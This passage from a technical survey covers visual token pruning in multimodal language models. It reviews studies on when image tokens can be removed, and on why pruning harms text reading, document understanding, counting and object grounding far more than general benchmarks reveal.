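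Deleting a large group can matter even if its members say nothing about the image, because attention weights must sum to one. Let m be the total weight of the dead tokens, and suppose that they all have the same value vector $\bar v$. Deleting them changes the output of an attention head from

$$\sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{dead}} \alpha_i v_i + m\,\bar v \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{1-m}\sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{dead}} \alpha_i v_i$$

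Removing dead tokens increases the attention weights of the remaining tokens by the same factor and removes a constant that was present throughout training. Fan and colleagues found that dead tokens receive less than 8% of text-to-image attention. If the removed tokens held 8% of the attention, the remaining weights would grow by about 9%.

Such a shift seems to do little damage by itself, since LLaVA-1.5 lost no performance when Fan and colleagues removed every dead token. Kim and colleagues found that removing one kind of token left the attention among the others largely intact. With DivPrune, which deletes several kinds at once, protecting the dead tokens brought the attention patterns involving them closer to those of the full model. Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that this caused the better scores. Their group score also includes attention from dead tokens to other tokens,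 so it overstates how much the others attend to them.

### The choice of reading tool

One reason to think dead tokens lack meaning is that EmbedLens cannot match them to sensible words, but that result depends on which vectors the tokens are compared with. A language model's vocabulary stores one vector per word piece, regardless of context. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with the vectors a language model produces for words within a sentence, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". They collected these vectors from about three million short image descriptions.

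GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the patch or its surroundings. Across 15 models, it rated 68% of visual tokens as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% when tokens were compared with the plain vocabulary, as in EmbedLens, and 24% with LogitLens, an older tool that converts a token into predictions of the next word. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of cases. The standard is lenient. A word also counts if it describes something elsewhere in the image, so a background patch that stores global information would count as interpretable.

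For LLaVA-1.5-7B, LatentLens found 55% to 62% of tokens interpretable, close to the 60% that Fan and colleagues call alive. The match may be a coincidence, but two of Krojer and colleagues' models with a CLIP encoder also had two groups of visual tokens, one much closer to text than the other. Models with the SigLIP encoder mostly had a single group, which fits the finding that dead tokens depend on the encoder. Fan and colleagues' classification is also based on the clusters and the removal tests, which do not require translating tokens into words.

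Uninterpretable tokens may still be useful. When Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to help a model classify whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. A token can presumably help locate an object without resembling any word for it. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether interpretable tokens influence a model's answers more than uninterpretable ones.

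## The layer after which image tokens can be removed

To find where visual tokens become redundant, researchers delete all of them at one layer of the language model, measure how much performance drops, and repeat the test at other layers. The earliest layer from which deletion causes no drop is the information horizon for that task and model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it is about halfway through the network for general questions and three-quarters of the way through for reading text in images. In newer models it comes later, and for reading it is close to the last layer.

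### Removing every token halfway through

*Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces the simplest method of this kind, Visual Tokens Withdrawal (VTW). The model processes the full sequence up to layer K, then drops all the visual tokens and continues with the text alone. VTW does not rank tokens, so it works with fast implementations of attention.

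To choose K, Lin and colleagues run 20 examples from the task with and without withdrawal, starting at layer 5 and moving deeper. At each layer they compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of output probabilities:

$$D_K = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{p_K(w)}$$

where p(w) is the probability that the full model gives to word piece w, and $p_K(w)$ is the probability after withdrawal at layer K. They pick the first layer at which the divergence is below 0.003. This rule needs no correct answers, only the model's own outputs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on ScienceQA, it selects layer 15.

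In their main comparison, they set K to 16 for this model, halfway through its layers. Computation fell to 55%, and scores on six tests hardly changed. MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, went from 1,866 to 1,872, and the largest loss was 0.1 points on MMBench. None of the six mainly tests reading. When they picked K at random between 8 and 24, with about the same average computation, POPE fell from 85.8 to 76.1 and MMBench from 64.1 to 55.6. ScienceQA fell by less than half a point.

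Lin and colleagues explain these results by "information migration", meaning that the question and answer tokens absorb the visual information through attention. As a control, they gave the model a plain white image and removed its tokens after layer 16. The model scored 845 on MME, lower than its 971 with no image. The text tokens had therefore taken in something misleading from the visual tokens by layer 16. They conclude that the migration happens within the first few layers, but this experiment shows only that it is complete by layer 16.

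Deleting only some of the image tokens also causes little loss in later layers. Xing and colleagues found a small loss at layer 16, which led them to PyramidDrop, and found that at layer 24 the number of visual tokens hardly mattered for TextVQA. When Endo and colleagues deleted 75% of the tokens after layer 16 or 24, they found little loss, even on grounding. Deleting them after layer 3 or 8 caused a clear loss, which they attribute to poor ranking rather than to a need for all the tokens. Deleting every token avoids this ambiguity because no ranking is needed.

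Endo and colleagues also point out that earlier pruning studies often add machine-read text from the photograph to the TextVQA prompt. The model then depends less on its visual tokens, so late pruning seems to harm its ability to read text in images less than it does.

### The information in a single token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measured how much each visual token contributes at each layer. For token k at layer i, they define its information as

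$$I_i(k) = p_i(y \mid \text{only token } k \text{ kept}) - p_i(y \mid \text{no visual token kept})$$

where y is the first word piece of the correct answer. All the visual tokens pass through the first i layers as usual, so both probabilities include whatever the text has absorbed by then. Suppose the correct answer is "yes". If the model gives it a probability of 0.60 with no visual tokens after layer 3, and 0.68 when one patch of a giraffe remains, the patch's information is 0.08. A token that lowers the probability has negative information.

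In the first seven layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the values differ widely between tokens. In a photograph of a baseball game, the tokens with the most information cluster around the player, and the grass contributes little. The differences shrink from about layer 9, and by layer 16 all the values are close to zero. On MME, layer 16 is also the first layer at which removing every visual token does not lower the model's score. On TextVQA, the values get close to zero and the tokens become removable at about layer 24.

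Wu, Wang and colleagues repeated the deletion test on two newer models. The general tests in this table are MME, ScienceQA and POPE, and the reading tests are TextVQA and OCRBench, which tests text recognition:

| Model | Layers | Horizon, general tests | Horizon, reading tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | about 16 (50% of depth) | about 24 (75%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | about 20 (71%) | about 27 (96%) |
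| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | about 20 (56%) | about 34 (94%) |

On reading tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore uses its visual tokens almost to the end. Removing them at layer 27 of 28 saves next to nothing.

### How the horizon depends on the task and the model

Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, ran an independent version of this test. They removed all visual tokens from the last layers of several models. CV-Bench here tests spatial understanding:

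| Model | Layers with visual tokens | ScienceQA | MME | POPE | CV-Bench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | all 32 | 68.8 | 1,456 | 86.4 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| | first 24 | 68.8 | 1,461 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| | first 16 | 68.7 | 1,457 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 18.1 |
| | first 12 | 69.0 | 1,470 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 |
| | first 8 | 65.7 | 856 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | all 28 | 87.2 | 1,696 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
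| | first 24 | 87.4 | 1,694 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| | first 20 | 87.4 | 1,683 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 |
| | first 16 | 87.2 | 1,634 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 |

As the cut moves to earlier layers, reading fails first, then spatial understanding, then object recognition. The decline can be abrupt: Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores almost 59 points lower on TextVQA when the visual tokens are removed after layer 20 than when they are removed after layer 24. Removing them at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B appeared to cause no loss on the six tests of VTW, but it lowers the TextVQA score by more than half.

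Shi and colleagues checked this order by swapping tokens instead of deleting them. They used pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the printed word, and replaced one image's visual tokens with the other's at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, swaps changed answers to reading questions most often at layer 22 (93% of cases) and answers to grounding questions most often at layer 18. The peak for reading lies within the range where deletion does the most damage.

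Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the later horizon of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to its greater visual ability. This is plausible for reading, where LLaVA-1.5-7B is weak, but ability cannot be the whole explanation. The two models score about the same on POPE, yet removing the visual tokens after 16 layers lowers Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by almost seven points and LLaVA-1.5-7B's by less than half a point. The models also differ in their encoders, training and number of layers, and three models are too few to separate these causes.

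*Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) cites work that located information about written text in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL but in the early layers of InternVL. The InternVL finding may be compatible with a reading horizon at layer 34 for InternVL3.5-8B, despite the apparent conflict, because the cited work altered the model's internal vectors instead of deleting tokens. A model may encode text early and still use the image tokens late.

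Text tokens also take up little information from the image in the early layers. *HiDrop* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the same instruction with different images and compared the resulting vectors of the instruction's tokens. These vectors were nearly the same for every image in the early layers and diverged in the middle layers. Deleting all visual tokens in the early or middle layers made performance collapse, while deleting them beyond layer 24 had almost no effect on it.

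They then trained a version in which the visual tokens enter the language model at layer 9, decrease in number through the middle layers and are removed after layer 25. It matched the original model's performance with about 90% fewer visual tokens. The network could adapt to this change during training, so the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 may still use visual tokens in its first eight layers.

### Random deletion in deep layers

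If all visual tokens hold the same information, ranking them is no better than deleting them at random. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested several ranking methods by deleting 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at one layer at a time. From about layer 16, none of the methods beat random deletion. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 87.5% deleted, random deletion matched the ranking methods after layer 21 on MME and layer 24 on TextVQA.

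They also added up the information in the tokens each pruning method kept in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the first seven layers, most methods kept more information than random deletion, and the diversity-based methods DivPrune and DART kept more than those that rank tokens by attention. By layer 14, random deletion kept more than any of them.

This helps explain why Kang, Park and colleagues got the best results by selecting tokens halfway through the network, where the text's attention already reflects the question and the visual tokens still matter.

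Results for models that operate computer screens are less consistent. *Where and How to Prune* (2026) reports that pruning at layer 8 or 16 generally worked better than at layer 1. *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (2026) found that navigation got gradually worse when tokens were ranked at deeper layers, because attention spread over the whole page.

Wu, Wang and colleagues propose combining an existing method in the early layers with random deletion in the deep ones, at layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 25 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They compared this with deleting everything at about the same depth and with VTW alone. The table gives average performance on seven tests relative to the full model, and the number of tokens is an average over all layers:

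| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 192 tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 64 tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTW alone | 83.2% | 59.3% | – |
| DART | 97.6% | 83.7% | 92.7% |
| DART, then all deleted | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| DART, then random deletion | 98.2% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| DivPrune | 97.6% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| DivPrune, then all deleted | 97.9% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| DivPrune, then random deletion | 97.9% | 94.9% | 96.9% |

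VTW does badly here partly because the comparison uses the average number of image tokens per layer. To average 192 tokens over 32 layers, VTW has to delete all 576 after about layer 11, and to average 64 it has to delete them after about layer 4. Lin and colleagues recommended layer 16 for this model. A fixed cut-off is therefore a poor way to save two-thirds of the tokens or more, but these scores do not show that it fails at layer 16.

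The same scores help show when information moves from the image tokens to the text tokens. On MME, the model scored 953 with the earlier cut, about what Lin and colleagues measured with no image, and 1,533 with the later one. The text tokens had therefore absorbed almost none of the image information useful for this test by layer 4, but well over half of it by layer 11. That is slower than Lin and colleagues' "first few layers" suggests.

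On LLaVA-1.5-7B, random deletion is at most 0.3 points better than deleting everything. The gain over DART alone must come mainly from the extra tokens that late deletion allows the model to keep in earlier layers. At an average of 64 tokens, DART alone keeps 5% of the tokens after layer 2. The combined version prunes one layer earlier but keeps 10% until layer 20.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, scores much lower on TextVQA when all visual tokens are deleted than when some are kept. With DART in the early layers, deleting all of them at layer 26 gave 76.3, and keeping a random quarter of the original tokens from layer 25 gave 82.7. With DivPrune, the scores were 75.8 and 82.8. In its last few layers, this model still needs visual tokens to read text, but nearly any quarter of them is enough. When ranked deletion does no better than random deletion, the tokens may be interchangeable but still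 carry useful information.

### What the measure leaves out

The information measure requires the correct answer, which is unavailable when a model is in use. When Wu, Wang and colleagues deleted the 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens with the least information at layer 10, performance rose by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. They conclude that the deleted tokens had drawn the model's attention away from important regions.

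The gains could arise even if the deleted tokens did not distract the model. If each of 576 tokens pushed the model slightly towards "yes" or "no" for reasons unrelated to the question, keeping the 144 that pushed hardest towards the correct answer would often turn a wrong answer into a right one, even though none of them showed anything relevant. A real pruning method could not achieve this improvement, because it would not know the correct answer. The improvement is also weak evidence that the deleted tokens did harm.

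The measure also misses information that depends on several tokens together. For example, each of the three patches that make up a house number could score zero on its own. Wu, Wang and colleagues tried the reverse measure, which removes one token and keeps all the others. It was no better for choosing tokens at layer 3 and worse at high pruning ratios, because a neighbouring token can usually make up for the missing one. Neither version captures what a group of tokens contributes. The horizon does not depend on this measure, because deleting all the tokens at a layer tests the whole group.

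Another limitation is that the measure covers only the first word piece of the answer, which is enough for "yes" or "no" but not for a sentence. As a check, Wu, Wang and colleagues averaged the probability of the correct word pieces over the whole answer. The average still dropped in the deeper layers, so the horizon is not limited to the first word piece. However, TextVQA answers are usually only a few words long, so the result may not extend to longer ones.

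### Captions and long reasoning

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) tested how the layer at which image tokens are removed affects different kinds of output, using the same images in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models. Single-token answers held up fairly well when the tokens were removed early. Captions came close to the full model's only when the tokens were kept until the later layers. The caption test is strict because it compares each caption with the full model's, so a different but accurate caption also counts as a loss.

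Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the visual tokens at a late layer with the same tokens from an earlier layer. The captions kept almost the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. The late layers seem to use information from the visual tokens without needing to process them much further. Removing the tokens prevents both, so a drop in performance after removal does not mean that the model was still processing the visual tokens.

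Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested eight recent models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. They removed all visual tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, scored as follows:

| Test | Full model | Last 5 layers without | Last 10 without | Last 15 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics with diagrams) | 72.3 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
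| LogicVista (visual logic) | 50.9 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| MMStar (perception and reasoning) | 68.0 | 67.5 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and false assumptions) | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 68.9 |

On these tests, the layer after which image tokens can be removed lies in roughly the last quarter of the network, and for LogicVista it may lie within the last five layers. InternVL3.5-8B could do without image tokens from about layer 20 on short general questions, but removing them at about layer 21 lowered its scores on these four tests by between 3 and 13 points. These tests are harder and also have longer answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of answer length.

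When a model reasons at length, its visual tokens can also be removed partway through the answer. Sammani and Deligiannis deleted them from every layer after a set number of generated tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34.4 on LogicVista with deletion after 50 tokens, 42.9 after 100 and 49.1 after 200, compared with 50.9 without deletion. Scores rise with later deletion partly because more answers end before the deletion happens. On HallusionBench, for example, the answers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 109 tokens, so deletion after 200 tokens affected very few of them.

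In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by removing the image at a fixed fraction of each answer. They used QVQ-72B-Preview, a model built for long reasoning, and excluded mathematics questions that it could answer without the image. Removing the image halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, whereas removing it early lowered it by about 20%. By the midpoint, the model had apparently written down most of what it would use from the image.

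A model may still use less of the image than would help it. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) also found that attention to the image fell to negligible levels as reasoning went on, but showing the image again at regular intervals improved results by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. A small loss after removing image tokens can therefore mean that the model had stopped using the image too soon.

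## Tasks that token reduction breaks: reading, documents, counting and grounding

Reading text requires visual tokens through more layers than naming objects does, and deleting tokens early harms reading more. Averaging scores over many tests hides these differences. A token reduction that barely affects answers about objects and colours can lower scores on dense infographics by a fifth and leave the model almost unable to locate objects.

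### One cut, twelve tests

Endo and colleagues used FastV to delete 75% of the visual tokens after layer 3 of their Llama 2 model and tested it on twelve datasets:

| Test | Task | All tokens | A quarter kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | Judging statements about spatial relations | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.1% |
| AI2D | Scientific diagrams | 54.3 | 52.4 | 3.5% |
| TallyQA | Counting | 59.3 | 57.1 | 3.7% |
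| POPE | Presence of objects | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.8% |
| VizWiz | Questions from blind people | 59.3 | 56.3 | 5.1% |
| GQA | General questions | 63.3 | 58.4 | 7.7% |
| VQAv2 | General questions | 78.9 | 72.7 | 7.9% |
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 54.9 | 31.8 | 42.0% |
| OCID-Ref | Grounding in cluttered scenes | 40.7 | 5.7 | 86.0% |
| RefCOCO | Grounding from short descriptions | 60.9 | 6.7 | 88.9% |
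| RefCOCO+ | Grounding from appearance | 55.0 | 6.1 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCOg | Grounding from longer descriptions | 56.3 | 5.1 | 91.0% |

Some of the small losses mean little. VSR statements are either true or false, so guessing would score about 50, and the full model scores only 13 points higher. When Endo and colleagues ran the model without any visual tokens, scores dropped substantially on most tests but not on AI2D and VizWiz, so those two are poor measures of what a model gets from an image.

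The text tokens might have absorbed the visual information in the first three layers, before FastV deleted any image tokens. To check this, Endo and colleagues recorded which tokens FastV kept and reran the model with only those tokens from the start. The scores hardly changed, so the model was answering from the surviving tokens, most of which came from the bottom of the image. Endo and colleagues conclude that many of these tests do not require a detailed understanding of the image. The check cannot rule out that the image encoder had already copied some information from the top of the image into the tokens at the bottom.

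Grounding worsens even with mild pruning. Deleting half the tokens lowered the average grounding score by 45%, and the score fell roughly linearly towards zero as the pruning ratio rose.

### Documents and small print

Losses on reading tests depend heavily on the kind of text. Wu, Wang and colleagues halved the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DART and DivPrune:

| Test | All tokens | DART | DivPrune |
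|---|---|---|---|
| MME (general perception and reasoning) | 2,313 | 2,295 | 2,291 |
| MMBench (general multiple choice) | 79.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 85.4 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 94.9 | 88.5 | 92.7 |
| OCRBench (text recognition) | 88.5 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 82.3 | 64.4 | 73.9 |

DART lost 22% on InfoVQA and less than 1% on MME. The text in a photograph is often a sign or label large enough to cover many patches, while an infographic contains dozens of small captions and numbers, and a question may require two of them. A word spread over several patches is also easy to lose, because the model may need all of those patches to read it.

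The choice of method also matters more on these tests. The two methods score within half a point of each other on MMBench, a general test, but DivPrune leads by almost ten points on InfoVQA.

With heavier pruning, the model loses much of its ability to read, even with DivPrune. Peng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OCRBench, where it scored 78.3 with all its tokens. Using DivPrune, it scored 65.4 with a third of them, 57.5 with 22% and 40.8 with a ninth. Using FastV and a ninth of the tokens, it scored 18.9. On ScienceQA, DivPrune lowered the score only from 89 to 76 at the same ratio. Peng and colleagues found text recognition to be the most fragile of the six abilities they tested.

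Pruning can appear harmless when a model already reads text poorly. SEED-Bench-2-Plus consists of multiple-choice questions about charts, maps and web pages. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores only 38.8 on it with all 576 tokens, and three of the methods that Peng and colleagues tested stayed within 4% of that score with 64 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B drops from 69.6 to 51.0 with a ninth of its tokens, even with DivPrune. LLaVA-1.5 probably could not read most of the small print even with all its tokens, so pruning removed little that it could use. Since so many pruning experiments use LLaVA-1.5, published results are likely to understate the harm to models that read well.

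### Machine-read text in the prompt

Published losses on TextVQA vary widely. When Wen and colleagues deleted 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens with FastV, the score fell 8%, from 58.2 to 53.6, whereas Endo and colleagues report a loss of 42%. The two experiments use different models, but it probably matters more that Endo and colleagues left out the machine-read text that many studies add to the prompt. When that text is included, a model asked for the brand name on a bottle can often pick it from the list of words.

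The extra text can hide a large loss in reading ability. In a test by Wu, Wang and colleagues, VTW removed all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens after about layer 4. The MME score was about as low as with no image, but the TextVQA score was still 43.0, compared with 58.3 for the full model. Shi and colleagues kept the tokens for eight layers and measured only 9.7 on TextVQA. Keeping the image for longer should not make reading worse, so the 43.0 most likely comes from machine-read words in the prompt.

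If so, the image adds only about 15 points to the TextVQA score of 58. Wen and colleagues report almost the same full-model score, which suggests they used the same kind of prompt. FastV's loss of 4.6 points would then be about 30% of what the image contributes, which is much closer to the result without machine-read text.

### Counting

The loss on TallyQA was surprisingly small, because counting correctly normally requires seeing every object, and FastV had removed most of the tokens from the upper part of the image. Selecting tokens on a regular grid, which covers the whole image, scored 58.1, only one point more than FastV. One explanation is that many of the questions concern a few large objects. The full model also gets about four in ten questions wrong, so the test can't show much about how removing tokens affects counts that were already too difficult for it.

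The number and size of the objects should strongly affect how well a model counts after token reduction. Suppose a model can count an object if at least one of its patches survives, and random deletion keeps a quarter of the tokens. If an image has two objects of ten patches each, both survive 89% of the time. If it has ten objects of three patches each, all ten survive less than 1% of the time. The encoder may soften this effect by spreading information about each object to other tokens, but a crowded scene should still be much harder than one with two large objects.

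LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 24 points on counting questions when ToMe merged half its tokens. This loss is not directly comparable with the TallyQA results, because pruning does not fuse similar objects as merging can, but it shows that some counting tests are much more sensitive to token reduction. TallyQA is therefore weak evidence that pruning preserves counting accuracy in general.

### What grounding demands

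Grounding tests usually compare the model's box A with the correct box B by their intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A grounding answer counts as correct if the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true boxes exceeds 0.5. If the predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s), which falls to 0.5 at s = 1/3. For an object five patches wide, a shift of two patches therefore makes the answer wrong, even if the model correctly identifies the object and which side of the image it is on.

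Positional bias accounts for only part of the collapse, because random deletion has no such bias and also does badly. Wen and colleagues deleted 77.8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens and tested the model on eight sets of grounding questions. The full model's average accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 23.2% for random deletion, 22.7% for pooling, 18.8% for FastV and 4.8% for SparseVLM. The paper mislabels these averages as shares of the full model's performance. Random deletion actually kept 40% of the full model's score and FastV 33%. All the individual scores are multiples of 1/101, which suggests about a hundred questions per set, so the difference between random deletion and pooling could easily be due to chance.

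### Wrong position numbers

A second cause is the renumbering of the remaining tokens. The language model infers a patch's location mainly from its position number, but methods that delete tokens before the language model often renumber the rest consecutively. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the bottom row of the image has the numbers 553 to 576. If a method deletes every second token and renumbers the rest, the bottom row gets the numbers 277 to 288, which originally belonged to row 12 of 24. To the model, an object at the bottom of the image then seems to be in the middle.

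Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, tested a simple remedy, which is to let each surviving token keep its original number. They deleted half the visual tokens in five models, keeping those with the most attention from the encoder's class token. Average grounding performance relative to each full model was:

| Model | New consecutive numbers | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
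| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.8% | 92.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 63.3% | 86.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B (Llama 3) | 56.0% | 85.2% |
| MiniGPTv2 | 3.7% | 79.0% |
| Shikra | 10.1% | 54.4% |

The tokens are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the numbering. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.4 with the new numbers and 61.4 with the original ones, compared with 61.9 for the full model, so the numbering error barely shows up on a general test. Renumbering also affects random deletion. After random deletion, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 17.6% of its RefCOCO performance with new numbers and 80.3% with the original ones.

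In the most extreme case, MiniGPTv2's accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 87.4% to 18.6% after 1% of its tokens were removed. The model has only 256 visual tokens, so this removed two or three and could shift the others by no more than three places. The more likely cause is a second error that Chien and colleagues describe. A program that picks the highest-scoring tokens may return them in order of score, and numbering them in that order scrambles their positions in the image. VisPruner avoids this by putting the remaining tokens back in their original order.

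Renumbering the remaining tokens can hurt performance even when they are not scrambled. Chien and colleagues also selected tokens at regular intervals, which should preserve their order. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 15.2% of its performance on RefCOCO when the selected tokens were numbered consecutively, and 85.1% when they kept their original numbers.

Endo and colleagues scrambled their model's position information without deleting any tokens. The average grounding score fell from 53.2 to 8.0, but GQA fell only from 63.3 to 60.3, and even VSR, which is supposed to test spatial relations, fell only from 63.3 to 59.2.

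The language model depends on these numbers partly because the encoder passes on little exact information about position. Chien and colleagues trained a linear model to identify a patch's position from its vector in LLaVA's encoder. Its accuracy was 98.4% at layer 1, 61.9% at layer 12 and 2.6% at layer 23, where the language model takes its input. With 576 possible positions, 2.6% is still well above chance, and the vectors may show a patch's rough area even when its exact position is lost.

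### Correct numbers are not enough

FastV keeps the original numbers and still fails at grounding. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Nüwa*, compared its numbering with that of VisionZip, which numbers the surviving tokens consecutively. They then gave both methods a third scheme, which stretches the numbers of the surviving tokens to span the full original range while preserving their relative distances. With an average of 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 tokens, the scores on the RefCOCO test set were:

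| Method | Its own numbering | Stretched numbering |
|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 4.5 | 21.4 |
| FastV | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Pooling | 23.0 | – |
| No reduction | 58.3 | – |

Stretching the numbers helped VisionZip a great deal and FastV only slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that grounding fails mainly because a complete spatial frame of reference is lost. This explanation fits VisionZip better than FastV, which seems to fail mainly because it keeps tokens from the wrong part of the picture. Pooling, which keeps an evenly spaced coarse grid, did better than either method, even after their numbers were stretched.

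Their own method, Nüwa, divides the image into regions, chooses tokens within each region and merges nearby patches into most of the chosen tokens. It then uses the text to prune again inside the language model. With 128 tokens, it scored 45.1 on the same test. Without the division into regions, it scored 6.4, while its GQA score changed by less than a point. The regions affect both which tokens survive and how the method numbers them, so this experiment does not show how much each effect contributes.

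Some of the loss seems unavoidable at high pruning ratios. With 64 tokens, Nüwa kept 94.9% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on ten question-answering tests but only 47.2% on grounding. When eight of every nine tokens are removed, the remaining ones may be too far apart to show where an object ends.

Selecting tokens by score can make this worse. In *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy*, Wang, Yang and Shen (2026) give an example in which the highest-scoring tokens cluster on an elephant's tail and miss its head and body. The tail may be enough to recognise the animal, but a model needs the whole outline to draw a box around it. The clustering occurred even when they picked the relevant words of the question by hand, so better text guidance alone would not solve it. They instead smooth the scores over neighbouring patches and then choose a set of tokens that represents the whole image.

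### Tests that a smaller picture can pass

If a test needs little detail, shrinking the image before encoding it should work about as well as choosing tokens carefully. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* compares the two with Qwen2-VL-7B, which accepts images of almost any size. Dividing the width and height by D removes a share C of the tokens, where

$$1 - C = \frac{1}{D^2}$$

so halving both removes 75%. The table sets this against the best of four methods on each test (FastV, VisionZip, PruMerge+ and DART):

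| Test | All tokens | Shrunken image, 75% fewer | Best method, 75% fewer | Shrunken image, 89% fewer | Best method, 89% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 78.9 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.0 |
| OCRBench | 80.7 | 64.9 | 52.5 | 48.8 | 41.0 |
| ChartQA | 81.6 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 24.8 | 48.4 |
| Average of eight tests, relative | 100% | 91.0% | 84.9% | 77.6% | 72.5% |

When the image was shrunk to a tenth of its width and height, which removes 99% of the tokens, the model still scored 51.6 on MMBench, about two-thirds of its full score. Many of these questions need only a rough impression of the picture. A shrunken image also has the practical advantage that its tokens form a complete grid with consistent position numbers.

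On ChartQA, which asks questions about charts, shrinking the image blurs every label at once, so the score collapses when the labels become illegible. Pruning keeps some patches at full sharpness, and these may include the number needed to answer. OCRBench also tests reading, but there shrinking scores higher than pruning at both ratios. Its text may be larger and fill more of the image, which would make seeing the whole image blurred more useful than seeing only parts of it sharply.

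The paper proposes a stricter test, VTC-Bench, which keeps only questions the model answers correctly from the full image but incorrectly from the shrunken one. At 75% reduction, the four methods answered between 50% and 54% of these questions correctly on average. The paper takes this as proof that such methods are necessary for hard questions. But shrinking scores zero on this set by construction, so any method that fails on somewhat different questions would score higher than shrinking.

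On the remaining questions that the model could answer from the shrunken image, the four methods still failed 13% to 15% of the time. A quarter of the pixels was enough to answer these questions, so the methods must have lost something more basic than fine detail.

Researchers still often evaluate new methods on general tests. In *Structured Redundancy Modeling for Efficient Visual Token Pruning in High-Resolution MLLMs*, Song, Kim and Kong (2026) report that LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept 100.0% of its performance on nine image tests with 640 of its 2,880 visual tokens. TextVQA is the only one of the nine devoted to reading, and none involves scanned documents or grounding. With fewer tokens, the model could therefore maintain its performance on these tests and still do much worse at reading an invoice or locating an object.

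### Instruction following

In a few cases, pruning improves the score. When Peng and colleagues used DivPrune to keep 22% of InternVL3-8B's visual tokens, its score rose from 72.2 to 79.8 on MIA-Bench, which measures how well a response follows detailed instructions. They suggest that the instruction text has more influence on the response when there are fewer visual tokens.

That explanation is incomplete, because the gain did not grow steadily as more tokens were removed and did not occur in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DivPrune scored 79.7 with a third of the tokens, 79.8 with 22% and 71.0 with a ninth, while G-Prune scored 81.6, 74.7 and 88.7 at the same ratios. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 70.2 to 61.3 with the same method and ratio that had helped InternVL3-8B, and every other method also lowered its score.

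The gain does not seem to come from choosing the right tokens either. Deleting tokens at random before the language model raised InternVL3-8B's score from 72.2 to between 77 and 81, depending on the ratio. Deleting them at random after layer 2 left the score close to the full model's, between 72.0 and 74.5.

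## How much information a text token and an image token carry

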